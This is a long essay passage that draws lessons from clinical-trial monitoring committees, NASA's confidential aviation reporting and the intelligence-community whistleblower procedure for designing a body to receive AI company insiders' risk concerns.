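The Coronary Drug Project, an older trial, shows what can happen when the early results are good. It began in 1966 and enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. They took a placebo or one of five treatments intended to lower or alter blood fats. Paul Canner describes how the trial was monitored in DeMets, Furberg and Friedman's *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (2006).

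One of the drugs was clofibrate. On three occasions in the first 30 months, the death rate on clofibrate was lower than on placebo by a z-score of more than 1.96. The committee did not act, because its members knew that with repeated looks at five treatments, the chance of a spurious difference somewhere might be as high as 30 or 35%. When the trial ended in 1974, 25.5% of the men on clofibrate had died, against 25.4% on placebo. Doctors now rarely use the drug, according to *Should We Use PPAR Agonists to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk?*, because trials have consistently found more deaths on it than on placebo.

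The trial also showed how evidence without a comparison group can mislead. Men who took at least 80% of their clofibrate had a five-year death rate of 15.0%, compared with 24.6% for those who took less. Among men on placebo, the corresponding rates were 15.1% and 28.2%. Without the placebo figures, the clofibrate results could have been mistaken for proof that the drug worked when taken properly. Men who took their pills reliably evidently differed from the others in some way that the researchers could not fully explain.

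The project stopped three of the five treatments early. It stopped high-dose oestrogen first, in 1970, when 6.2% of the men taking it had suffered another non-fatal heart attack, against 3.2% on placebo, a z-score of 4.11. In 1971 the committee stopped dextrothyroxine because of excess deaths, although the z-score was only 1.88. The members had first searched 48 patient characteristics and found one group in which the drug seemed to increase deaths and another in which it seemed to reduce them. Because they distrusted patterns found this way, they waited several months and checked these against new deaths only. The drug still seemed harmful in the first group but no longer seemed protective in the second. They voted unanimously to stop it in the first group and by seven to six to stop it in the second.

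Low-dose oestrogen was stopped in 1973, partly because it was causing blood clots and partly because continuing looked futile. By then, 19.9% of the men taking it had died, compared with 18.8% of those on placebo. For oestrogen to show a statistically significant survival benefit by the end of the trial, only about 1.5% of the surviving men taking it would have had to die in the remaining year or so, compared with 6.4% of those on placebo.

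### Why less evidence is usually enough for harm

A committee can reasonably ignore 1.96 for a benefit but act on 1.88 for a harm, because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If it wrongly drops a new drug with no proven benefit, the patients in the trial lose little that they could have counted on, but if it wrongly keeps a harmful one, some of them may die. There is also no ethical reason to keep giving people a drug merely to prove beyond doubt that it is dangerous.

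The threshold for stopping a trial is usually lower for harm than for benefit, and regulators accept this (King & Spalding, *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*, a law firm's summary of the 2024 draft). DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) describe a trial of metoprolol, which doctors feared might be dangerous in heart failure. The interim threshold for benefit was 3.5, while the threshold for harm started at 2.6 and fell to 2.3.

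A low threshold for stopping a trial over harm also produces false alarms. In a trial of atenolol after heart attacks, deaths were at first higher on the drug by about two standard errors. The committee let the trial continue, and after 16,000 patients the drug was found to cut deaths by 15%. DeMets, Pocock and Julian warn that wrongly stopping a trial can permanently ruin a good treatment's reputation, because there may never be a second trial.

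The argument for stopping early is also weaker when doctors already believe in the drug, since a doubtful result may not change what they prescribe. Vesnarinone had cut deaths by more than half in a small heart failure trial, and enthusiasm for it was high. In the large trial that followed, the committee could see that a benefit had become very unlikely, but it continued until the harm was statistically clear. In the end, 292 patients died on the higher dose and 242 on placebo. The result was convincing, but patients had kept taking a drug that the committee had growing reason to suspect.

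### When committees depart from their boundaries

Crossing a boundary doesn't oblige a committee to stop a trial. The CHARM programme tested candesartan in 7,599 patients with heart failure. By March 2001, 260 patients on the drug and 339 on placebo had died, a difference that crossed the boundary for benefit. The committee unanimously chose to continue. Its members noted that two of the programme's three component trials were not significant, that specialists had yet to review many of the reported events, and that patients had not been followed for long. They also suspected that chance had exaggerated the early benefit. In the committee's own account, published by DeMets and colleagues, the estimated reduction in the death rate fell from 24% at that meeting to 9% at the end of the programme. After March 2001, slightly more patients died on the drug than on placebo.

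Ellenberg would probably object to the last of the committee's reasons. She argues that members who disregard a boundary because they doubt the effect is so large should have asked for a stricter boundary in the first place. The CHARM committee had a partial answer, because its charter required proof beyond reasonable doubt as well as a crossed boundary. The wider dispute over early stopping is unresolved. Critics point out that it exaggerates a treatment's benefit. Defenders reply that the exaggeration is small and correctable, and that withholding a life-saving treatment to refine an estimate is hard to justify.

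Committees also recommend stopping trials that have not crossed a stopping boundary. One trial tested whether beta-carotene, with vitamin A, could prevent lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers. Lung cancer was 28% more common among participants taking the supplements, but this increase did not meet the trial's criteria for stopping. The committee still recommended ending treatment 21 months early because a Finnish trial had just found a similar result, which a boundary calculated from a single trial could not have taken into account.

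### Judging AI concerns on incomplete evidence

A body that receives AI risk concerns can decide in advance which kinds of finding would oblige it to investigate, though it will seldom have a measure as clear as a z-score. Deciding in advance matters even when nobody expects trouble. In the heart rhythm trial, the committee wrote down a threshold for harm when most cardiologists thought harm was implausible, so its members had a standard that did not depend on their beliefs about the drugs.

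The condition attached to alpha spending is a particular problem for such a body, because an insider usually comes forward after seeing an alarming result, so the result itself prompts the review. AI companies run many tests, and some will look alarming by chance. The body would need to ask how many similar tests the company had run and whether the result recurs in a new one. The Coronary Drug Project committee did the same with its doubtful subgroups.

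The body will also need stronger evidence to urge a company to withdraw a model than to ask it for more data, because a false alarm does much less harm if it leads only to a request for data. The body should record its reasons for each decision at the time, including decisions to do nothing. The heart rhythm committee's decision to wait in September 1988 looks bad from the death counts alone, but more defensible once the missing reports are taken into account. Others can eventually judge a trial's committee against the published results, but a confidential inquiry into an AI model may never lead to any, and the written record could then be the only way to find out whether the body judged well.

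## What has happened when a committee's independence was tested?

Trial sponsors usually create the data monitoring committees that check them. David DeMets, a biostatistician with 30 years' experience on such committees, said in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that even when a trial's steering committee picks the members, the sponsor must approve them. The sponsor also normally pays the members and can reject their advice.

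Most specialists accept that the sponsor should make the final decision. Grant, Altman and colleagues (2005) reviewed the literature, surveyed trials and interviewed experienced committee members for a British project called DAMOCLES. Their paper, *Issues in data monitoring and interim analysis of trials*, reports a general but not unanimous view that committees should advise rather than decide, because the trial's organisers are ultimately responsible for its conduct. This is reasonable, since a company can hardly be responsible for a trial that someone else controls. But if the sponsor rejects the committee's advice, the members can only argue, resign or look for somebody else to tell.

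### The VIGOR trial of Vioxx

In January 1999 the drug company Merck began a trial called VIGOR to show that its new painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was easier on the stomach than an older drug, naproxen. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) reports that the trial had 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and that those on Vioxx took twice the dose approved for osteoarthritis. That May the FDA approved the drug for osteoarthritis and some kinds of pain, so Merck was already selling it when the trial's monitoring committee first met.

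Michael Weinblatt, a rheumatologist at Brigham & Women's Hospital in Boston, chaired the five-member committee. *Timeline* (2007), NPR's chronology of Vioxx, gives the sequence of meetings. In October 1999 the members saw fewer ulcers and less bleeding on Vioxx, as Merck had hoped. In November they discussed heart problems. Of roughly 4,000 patients on Vioxx, 79 had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen. According to the minutes, "while the trends are disconcerting, the numbers of events are small." The committee voted to continue and to meet again in a month.

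There were enough events to raise concern. If the two drugs had been equally safe, the 120 events should have split about evenly. They split 79 to 41, which gives a z-score of about 3.5. The committee in the heart rhythm trial had seen a similar score in September 1988, based on only 22 deaths. But a committee that looks at many kinds of side effect will sometimes see an alarming gap by chance, so waiting a month to see whether this one lasted was defensible.

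At the final meeting, in December, the risk of death or serious heart problems was still twice as high on Vioxx. The committee again voted to continue the trial, but decided that Merck should draw up a plan to analyse the heart results before it ended. Merck wanted to wait and combine them with results from other Vioxx studies. Weinblatt pressed for an immediate analysis, and in February 2000 the two sides compromised. Merck would analyse the heart problems reported by 10 February, at least a month before the last patient left the trial.

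The compromise made Vioxx look safer than it was. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks during the trial, but the paper Merck submitted to the New England Journal of Medicine included only 17. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, later published a formal expression of concern about the omission. The authors replied that the three missing heart attacks happened after a cut-off date set in advance. The editors answered that the date appeared to have been chosen shortly before the trial ended, and that it was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems.

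The published wording also made the heart risk harder to see. As Berman points out, the paper gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx. It reported a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen instead of stating that heart attacks were almost five times as common on Vioxx.

### The chair's ties to Merck

Weinblatt reported that he and his wife owned $72,975 of Merck stock on a disclosure form he filled in on 7 February 2000, two months after the committee's last meeting. On 15 February he agreed to join a Merck advisory board on Vioxx. He signed the contract on 6 March, when some patients were still taking the trial drugs. The contract was for 12 days' work over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all.

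Another member had ties to Merck. *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006), a blog post that quotes NPR's investigation at length, reports that David Bjorkman first told NPR he had not spoken for Merck while on the committee. He then checked his records and found that he had given talks for its speakers bureau in the summer of 1999. A Merck employee also wrote the minutes and attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, which defeated the purpose of a closed session.

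Weinblatt told NPR in writing that he had exercised his independent medical judgment throughout. He "deeply" resented the suggestion that the advisory work created a conflict, because the committee had finished its task by the time he did it. A lawyer for Merck said the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. Weinblatt's dispute with Merck over the heart analysis also counts in his favour, since a chair who only wanted to please the company would have had no reason to insist on the analysis.

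The committee defended itself on medical grounds, saying it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart problems, naproxen was preventing them, or both. VIGOR had no placebo group, which could have settled the matter. But Shari Targum, an FDA medical officer who reviewed the data, noted that no placebo-controlled trial supported the idea that naproxen protects the heart. She also concluded that naproxen would be the preferred drug for the heart whatever the explanation.

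Targum's second point seems to me the stronger one for patients in the trial.

 

Patients on Vioxx faced twice the heart risk of patients on naproxen, whether Vioxx raised the risk or naproxen lowered it. That distinction mattered more to people outside the trial, who might otherwise have taken no drug. Still, the committee had to weigh the heart risk against a benefit, since Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, and the trial had only a few months left. Three outside experts, Eric Topol, Paul Armstrong and Curt Furberg, told NPR that in retrospect the trial should have ended early.

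A later Vioxx trial did compare the drug with a placebo, and in September 2004 its monitoring committee recommended ending the trial because it saw more heart problems on Vioxx after 18 months. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told CNN (2004) that the company withdrew the drug less than a week after looking at the data. Merck acted quickly once a committee clearly advised it to stop, but the VIGOR committee never gave it that advice.

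By the time of the withdrawal, about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx. According to research in the Lancet, the drug had caused an estimated 88,000 heart attacks, 38,000 of them fatal. Blaming the committee for most of this would be unfair, because the drug stayed on sale for three and a half years after the FDA published the full VIGOR data in February 2001.

Nobody can establish whether the stock or the contract affected Weinblatt's judgment. Ellenberg makes the same point about such ties in general, and this uncertainty is a good reason to forbid them. Even if the committee's decision was honest and correct, the chair's finances gave outsiders a reason to distrust it.

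The VIGOR committee was flawed, but it was still better than none because it left minutes and votes that others could examine years later. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that another Vioxx trial, protocol 078, had no monitoring committee, which Merck revealed only when the FDA raised safety questions in December 2001.

### AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic illness in a US trial. BioSpace's *U.S. Officials* reported that the analysis covered 32,449 participants and 141 cases. The data ran only to 17 February, according to IFLScience. AstraZeneca said in its press release that the monitoring committee had found no safety concerns.

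The committee had seen more recent data. Late that Monday it wrote to AstraZeneca and to two federal bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority. Shortly after midnight, NIAID published a statement saying the committee was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information, giving "an incomplete view of the efficacy data". NPR's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Trial Data Questioned By Safety Board* (2021) called the statement unusual, and Gale (2021) noted in Bloomberg that the agency did not elaborate. NIAID urged the company to review the data with the committee, and AstraZeneca said it was "looking into it", according to KFF Health News.

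The committee's own figures came out the same day, after The New York Times obtained its letter. ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021) summarised the letter as accusing the company of deliberately misleading the public, and put the committee's efficacy estimate at 69 to 74%. Later that week AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%.

The committee could bypass AstraZeneca because a public agency had convened it. Advisory Board (2021), a health care research firm, described it as overseeing the trial under the National Institutes of Health, of which NIAID is a part. Its members did not depend on the company for their seats, and they had an obvious place to take their complaint. They also did not have to decide whether to go to the press, because they reported to the agency, which made a short statement that contained no confidential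 results.

Going public had a downside. Pink Sheet's *AstraZeneca Vaccine’s ‘Big Gap’* described the episode as the latest threat to public trust, while governments were trying to persuade people to be vaccinated. The correction was also small. It was three percentage points, much less than the margin of error around 79%, which was based on only 141 cases, and the final figure was above the committee's own range. A reader who saw only the headlines might have concluded that the vaccine didn't work.

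But a private complaint would have left the 79% figure in place until the company chose to change it. NIAID published within hours, so nobody knows whether AstraZeneca would have corrected the figure quietly given a day or two. The agency's wording held up better than the letter's accusation because the agency said only that the data might be out of date and asked for newer data. A body that corrects a company in public should probably be just as restrained, particularly when its own estimate is uncertain.

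### When the sponsor is a public agency

Public agencies can also put pressure on their committees. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Women's Health Initiative, a group of large trials in older women. Ellenberg recounts that the institute's staff saw the interim data, took part in the monitoring sessions and would not let the committee discuss its recommendations without them. At times they pressed the committee on what to recommend.

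This apparently happened more than once. According to a 2009 paper on the institute's procedures, when the institute was unhappy with a recommendation, it worked with the committee on a revised version that the institute would accept. Ellenberg objects that such pressure undermines the idea of an independent expert committee. Many of the experts also depended on the National Institutes of Health for research funding, which gave them a reason not to persist.

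The institute later changed its policy to allow sessions without its staff. NIAID had gone further and excluded any staff member with a scientific role in a study from monitoring its interim results. The AstraZeneca case therefore differs from the Women's Health Initiative in that the committee could take its complaint about a company to an outside agency, not in that one committee was public and the other private. In the Women's Health Initiative, the agency that received the advice was the one that wanted it changed.

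### What committee members report

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they don't show how often committees come under pressure. Surveys give a more reassuring but limited picture. *Understanding the functions and operations of data monitoring committees* (Calis, Archdeacon and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey for the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative of 76 committee members, 52 people who organised committees for sponsors and 15 representatives of the centres that analyse trial data. It also reports on focus groups with 42 participants, including patients, regulators and sponsors.

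Committee members reported that they could work independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. It is hard to know how strongly this supports their independence, because most recommendations are to continue the trial, which is usually what the sponsor wants. A committee that had come to share its sponsor's outlook would also report that its advice was always accepted. A better test would look only at cases in which the committee wanted to stop a trial and the sponsor did not.

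Only six of the 72 members who answered the question about training had received any formal training, and 68 did not know of any training programme. Participants said there were no standards for members' qualifications. More than a decade earlier, Grant and colleagues had also found that members had received little training and that there was no evidence for judging the suggested approaches.

People evidently learn this work by doing it, which makes experienced members valuable and scarce. DeMets gave the shortage as a reason not to require a committee for every trial. The shortage also gives the chair considerable influence. The DAMOCLES project found the chair particularly influential and recommended someone experienced, impartial and able to draw out the other members. In VIGOR, the chair negotiated the analysis plan with Merck after the committee's last meeting, so his conflict of interest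 mattered more than another member's would have.

### Who defends the members in court?

Injured patients may sue a committee that lets a harmful trial continue, and stopping a promising trial could anger its sponsor. Ellenberg found it difficult to cite cases because all those her colleagues had worked on ended in confidential settlements. Members were still worried enough that several of the National Institutes of Health had begun to provide liability cover through contractors.

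Drug companies often indemnify committee members, promising to pay their legal costs and any damages. DeMets and colleagues have proposed standard wording for these contracts. Indemnified members may still have their defence run by the company's lawyers, whose first duty is to the company. After a disaster, the company's best argument might be that it relied on its independent committee, while the committee might best defend itself by arguing that the company withheld information.

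Merck's response to the Vioxx litigation illustrates the problem with having a company pay the lawyers who review its conduct. A special committee of its directors hired a law firm to review management's handling of the drug, and the firm found that management had acted responsibly. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue* quotes Jay Gould, a securities lawyer with no part in the litigation, who said the finding was no surprise. "We're not paid to be impartial," he said of law firms in that position.

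Ellenberg would prefer members to buy their own insurance and add the cost to their fee. But insurers would need to know how often members are sued and for how much, and the settlements that would show this are confidential. A new body for AI concerns would have no claims history, so it would probably need a public indemnity or its own reserve before people would agree to join.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

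A useful rule for VIGOR would have covered all income from Merck and continued for some time after the committee finished. Disclosure alone would not have protected the trial. Weinblatt disclosed his stock, but on a form dated after the meetings at which it mattered. Grant and colleagues concluded that sponsors should cover members' costs and keep any other reward too small to affect decisions, but a limit on committee fees would not have helped much here because the $60,000 was for separate advisory work.

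Some reformers would go further and have an independent public body choose the members. Ellenberg doubts that one organisation could find suitable experts for every industry trial. She suggests instead that the FDA could vet a company's nominees, as it does for its own advisory committees, or that a central ethics board could reject nominees too close to the sponsor. Her objection about finding experts is much weaker for AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. DeMets objects that complete separation from industry would deprive a committee of much of its expertise, which applies to AI at least as strongly.

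Keeping company staff out of private deliberations has fewer drawbacks and better support. Merck and the heart institute both had people present, and critics objected each time. Neither case proves that their presence changed a decision, but a committee loses little by asking them to leave once they have answered its questions.

Both drug cases also support giving the committee a role after it has made its recommendation. Grant and colleagues recommend that committees comment on a draft of the trial's final report. In VIGOR, members could then have objected to the missing heart attacks and the reversed comparison. AstraZeneca's committee could have caught the outdated figure before the announcement rather than after it. The company could ignore the comments, but it would then be publishing a misleading version knowing that the committee had objected.

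That threat works only if the committee can tell someone else. When Merck resisted the heart analysis, Weinblatt does not appear to have gone to anyone outside the company. If the committee's charter had required it to send the same request to the FDA, the regulator would have known about the heart problems in December 1999, before Merck received the trial's results. An AI body would have to choose its outside recipient carefully, because governments have their own stake in the AI race.

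## Where does the comparison with clinical trials fail, and which other reporting systems fill the gaps?

The VIGOR committee had its faults, but it received the trial data whether or not anyone at Merck was worried about them. A body for AI concerns would receive nothing until an insider decided to report a concern, and then only what that person had noticed, could get hold of and chose to pass on.

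### What a trial supplies that an AI company does not

A body that hears about one alarming test result needs to know how many similar tests the company ran, and the insider who reported it may not be able to say. Insiders also report only what worries them, so the body won't hear about a danger that nobody inside the company recognises. An interim trial report that raises no concerns is some evidence that a drug is safe, but a year without tips could mean either that a company is careful or that its staff are afraid to report.

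Trials also have a control group. Nobody can compare the world after a company releases a model with an otherwise identical world in which the company held it back. Researchers can usefully run the same test on a new model and an old one, but this shows only how the models differ on that test.

The outcome is also much less clear than in a clinical trial, where doctors may miscount deaths but agree on what counts as one. The AI disasters that insiders fear most have not happened, so the body would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a model's behaviour in tests. Experts disagree about what those signs mean. A trial also ends, whereas AI companies keep training new models and changing old ones. By the time the body reached a view, the company might have replaced the model, perhaps with a safer one.

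Drug companies accept monitoring committees largely because the regulators and journals they depend on expect them. An AI company can release a model without any comparable body reviewing it. The company might therefore welcome a body that receives risk concerns while its advice is easy to follow, but stop cooperating when the advice becomes harder to follow.

Finally, an employee of an AI company who hands over a test result risks retaliation, unlike a nurse who records a patient's heart attack as part of their job in a trial. The recipient body therefore has to protect the employee as well as the data, while a trial's monitoring committee mainly has to protect data.

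Tips do have the advantage that an insider can report something nobody planned for, such as a manager's pressure to reword a safety report, while a committee sees only what the trial's designers decided to measure. A tip from inside Merck might have exposed the three missing heart attacks before the VIGOR paper came out.

The parts of the committee model that concern members' own conduct mostly still apply despite these differences, but most of those that depend on a steady supply of data do not.

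| Feature of a monitoring committee | Would it work for AI concerns? |
|---|---|
| A charter agreed before any evidence arrives | Yes |
| Bans on financial ties, and a quorum that includes the necessary disciplines | Yes |
| Private deliberations and written reasons | Yes |
| An outside specialist who prepares the evidence | Partly, because the specialist would need access to the company |
| Regular meetings | Partly: they hide the arrival of a tip, but urgent cases cannot wait for them |
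| Numerical stopping boundaries | Rarely |
| Results that the sponsor has not seen | No, because the company runs the tests |
| Routine delivery of complete data | No, unless a law or contract requires it |

The committee model therefore offers little help with getting the information. Two American systems, one for pilots and one for intelligence officers, address this problem directly.

### A near miss that one airline kept to itself

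In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, began to descend too early and barely missed a mountain. United warned its own crews but not other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* calls the crash an accident waiting to happen. An AI company that discovers a dangerous flaw common to many models could likewise keep it to itself, which is a reason to have one body receive concerns from the whole industry.

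The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in May 1975. But pilots who describe a near miss are often admitting that they broke a rule, and the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. The agency recognised that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program" (quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*).

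The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power over pilots' licences, and it employed researchers who studied human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots were sceptical at first, according to AOPA, a pilots' association. Even so, the system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* credits much of the system's success to an industry advisory committee whose members helped design it. Prospective users of an AI body could likewise help design it.

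### How NASA removes a name

A report arrives with a detachable strip with the sender's name and address. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which covers the years to the end of 2023, staff stamp the report with the date and time, and two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports of the same event and may telephone the sender to clarify details.

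They remove the reporter's identity only after that. They return the strip to the sender, who keeps it as the only proof of the report, then delete the name, address and time stamp from their own records and destroy the original. An anonymous version of the report may go into a public database. Nobody can then make NASA reveal a name, because it no longer has one. NASA states that it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality while collecting more than 1.4 million reports.

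NASA keeps the sender's name long enough for its analysts to ask questions, then destroys it because someone might eventually obtain it. The drawback is that analysts cannot go back to the sender when a new question comes up a year later. That would be a serious loss for an AI concern, which may take months to investigate.

Pilots are also harder to identify from their reports than AI insiders would be. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into the same airports, so a report without a name could have come from many people. By contrast, only five people may know about an internal AI test, so removing the name from a report about the test would do little to protect the insider if the company saw the rest of the report.

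### What the immunity covers

The FAA offers pilots two separate protections. Under a federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016), the FAA will not use the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. The second protection applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. It may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

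1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip shows that the pilot met the deadline. The arrangement gives pilots a selfish reason to report but does not protect those who break rules deliberately or repeatedly.

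Unlike pilots, most AI insiders would be reporting their employer's conduct rather than their own mistakes. The FAA could promise pilots leniency because it would have imposed the penalty, but its waiver does not stop an airline from firing a pilot. The main threat to an AI insider comes from the company, so equivalent protection would have to come from the company or from a law that binds it.

As in clinical trials, whoever receives a concern should have no power to fire, sue or prosecute the person who brings it. This rules out the company's own managers and lawyers as the only channel. It also counts against a government office that might prosecute the insider for disclosing secrets.

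### What two million reports cannot measure

The system averaged about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports in total. These figures don't show how common any danger is.

Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. This does not show that flying became safer, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for the reduced flying, but not for unreported incidents. Pilots who expect a penalty have more reason to report than pilots whose mistake went unnoticed. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* states that people commonly treat the reports as a statistically valid dataset when they demonstrably are not one.

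Connell, who ran the system for years, thought it most useful for identifying threats and weaknesses, which NASA's guidance on risk treats as separate from estimating how probable they are. One report is enough to show that a runway sign is confusing. An AI body should likewise use reports to identify problems, and should not rank companies by the number of concerns it receives. Ten reports from one company and none from another might only mean that staff at the first trust the channel, and a public ranking would penalise the company for that trust.

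More reports also do not necessarily lead to more alerts. NASA issued 130 alerts in the first quarter, or one for every 11 reports, but over the whole period to 2023 it issued one for every 278. Funding may be part of the reason. While Connell was director, she told InvestigateWest that the system had been "flat-funded since 1997". About ten part-time experts read every report within three days, but they fully processed only a fifth. An AI body would probably receive far fewer reports and need much longer to check each one.

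NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. In one case from 2023, Los Angeles airport responded by agreeing to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather. Connell defended this lack of power by arguing that even a subtle appearance of bias can put people off reporting, so the system neither demands corrections nor monitors them. This works well when the correction is as minor as repainting a marking, but an AI company may have to delay its most valuable product, and an alert alone is unlikely to be enough. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a channel for technical staff in a government AI project that would have to resolve their concerns, not just record them. A body that receives AI risk concerns could similarly press a company to resolve them without having any power over the insider who reported them, so Connell's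 argument against making demands is weaker than her argument for independence.

Medicine's attempt to copy the aviation reporting system also gives reason for caution. In 2000, the US Department of Veterans Affairs signed an agreement with NASA to build a version for its hospitals, helped by a law that shields such reports from use in lawsuits. The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009) credits the aviation system with a central part in making flying safe, but argues that medicine was wrong to embrace incident reporting without question.

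### The intelligence agencies' "urgent concern" procedure

Intelligence officers are closer to AI insiders in one respect, because they may know about serious wrongdoing that they cannot lawfully make public. US law gives them a route to Congress through the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, a watchdog inside the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The current procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, has three steps:

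1. An employee or contractor who intends to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" takes the complaint to the inspector general.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible, and sends it to the Director with that decision.
3. The Director has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of the House and Senate, and may add comments.

The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first notify the Director and follow the Director's instructions on how to contact them securely.

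Much of this would suit an AI body. The deadlines are short, and the recipients can lawfully see secrets. An urgent concern can be a "serious or flagrant problem" that breaks no law, but it can't be a difference of opinion about public policy. A similar rule for AI would cover a misdescribed test result and exclude Jacob Coxon's general objection to the race between companies, which he was free to make in public. The weakness is the third step, where everything passes through the Director.

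### The complaint that stopped at the Director's office

On 12 August 2019 the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, received a complaint about President Trump. The complainant had heard from White House officials that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Atkinson noted signs that the complainant might be politically biased but found the complaint credible. On 26 August, the last day allowed, he sent it to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire.

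Schiff (2019), who chaired the House committee, calculated that Maguire had until 2 September to forward the complaint. Maguire's office instead asked the Justice Department whether he had to. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 3 September in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). At the time, an urgent concern had to relate to an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. The lawyers reasoned that a president's diplomatic call was not such an activity and that the president was not a member of the intelligence community. They concluded that Maguire had no duty to send the complaint to Congress, and referred it to the Justice Department's Criminal Division.

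This reading of the statute was at least arguable. Atkinson had relied on the Director's general responsibility for protecting elections from foreign interference, which was only loosely connected to a telephone call. But the people deciding were badly placed to do so. By the lawyers' own account, the Director works under the direction of the president, whom the complaint accused. The complainant had also heard that Trump wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet William Barr, the attorney general, who ran the Justice Department, so even an honest legal opinion from that department was bound to look like self-protection.

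Congress found out about the complaint because the law requires the inspector general to notify the committees of any dispute with the Director that the two cannot resolve. Maguire could therefore withhold the complaint's contents for a few weeks, but he could not hide its existence. Atkinson wrote to the House committee's leaders on 9 September, and in a second letter on 17 September he reported an "impasse" (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). Schiff published both letters two days later, according to PBS's *Read what the inspector general said about the urgent whistleblower concern* (2019). By 26 September the government had declassified the complaint.

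The government's other inspectors general protested that the Justice Department had undermined Atkinson's independence (Government Executive, *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion*, 2019). The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) replied that its opinion did not affect the laws against retaliation. That reply was irrelevant because protecting complainants from dismissal does not ensure that anyone acts on their complaints.

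### A partial repair

According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress in 2022 gave the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and removed the requirement that the activity fall under the Director's authority. Congress left the Director responsible for forwarding complaints and telling complainants how to reach Congress securely.

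A complaint filed in May 2025 tested the repaired procedure. It accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director, of restricting the distribution of classified information for political reasons, and her office's lawyers of failing to report a possible crime. The complaint did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026. *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions* (Klepper, 2026) reports that the complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of withholding it, which her office denied.

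The complaint may have been weak. PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard* reported that the inspector general's office had found the first accusation not credible and could not assess the second. A later inspector general, Christopher Fox, said he would not have called the complaint urgent. According to KRDO, he also described the underlying intelligence report as the most sensitive his office had ever received in such a complaint. That sensitivity may explain some of the delay.

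But the law entitles complainants to approach Congress even if the inspector general disbelieves them, once the Director has given instructions, and it sets no deadline for those instructions. In a letter that Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), two senior Democrats wrote that the complainant still had no instructions in late February. According to Fox, Gabbard said her lawyer had never told her they were outstanding. Whether or not that is true, the procedure had made a complainant wait for permission from the person accused. The two Democrats also objected that the complaint was heavily redacted and that Gabbard's office had cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the full intelligence report, which left them unable to check the accusation they had read.

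No official who may be implicated in a concern should control whether it is passed on. At an AI company this applies to the chief executive and the general counsel, and in government to any official whose own decisions are in question. The rule must also cover the supporting evidence and the instructions to the insider. The accused should still be able to reply, and the Director's right to attach comments is a sensible way to allow this, as long as the comments cannot delay delivery.

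An inspector general who can report to an outside body can still be fired. According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, and his administration put a hold on funding for the council that represents them. The intelligence inspector general has some protection because the president must give Congress detailed reasons 30 days before a dismissal, but Congress cannot use those reasons to block it.

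## Who can receive an AI insider's concern today?

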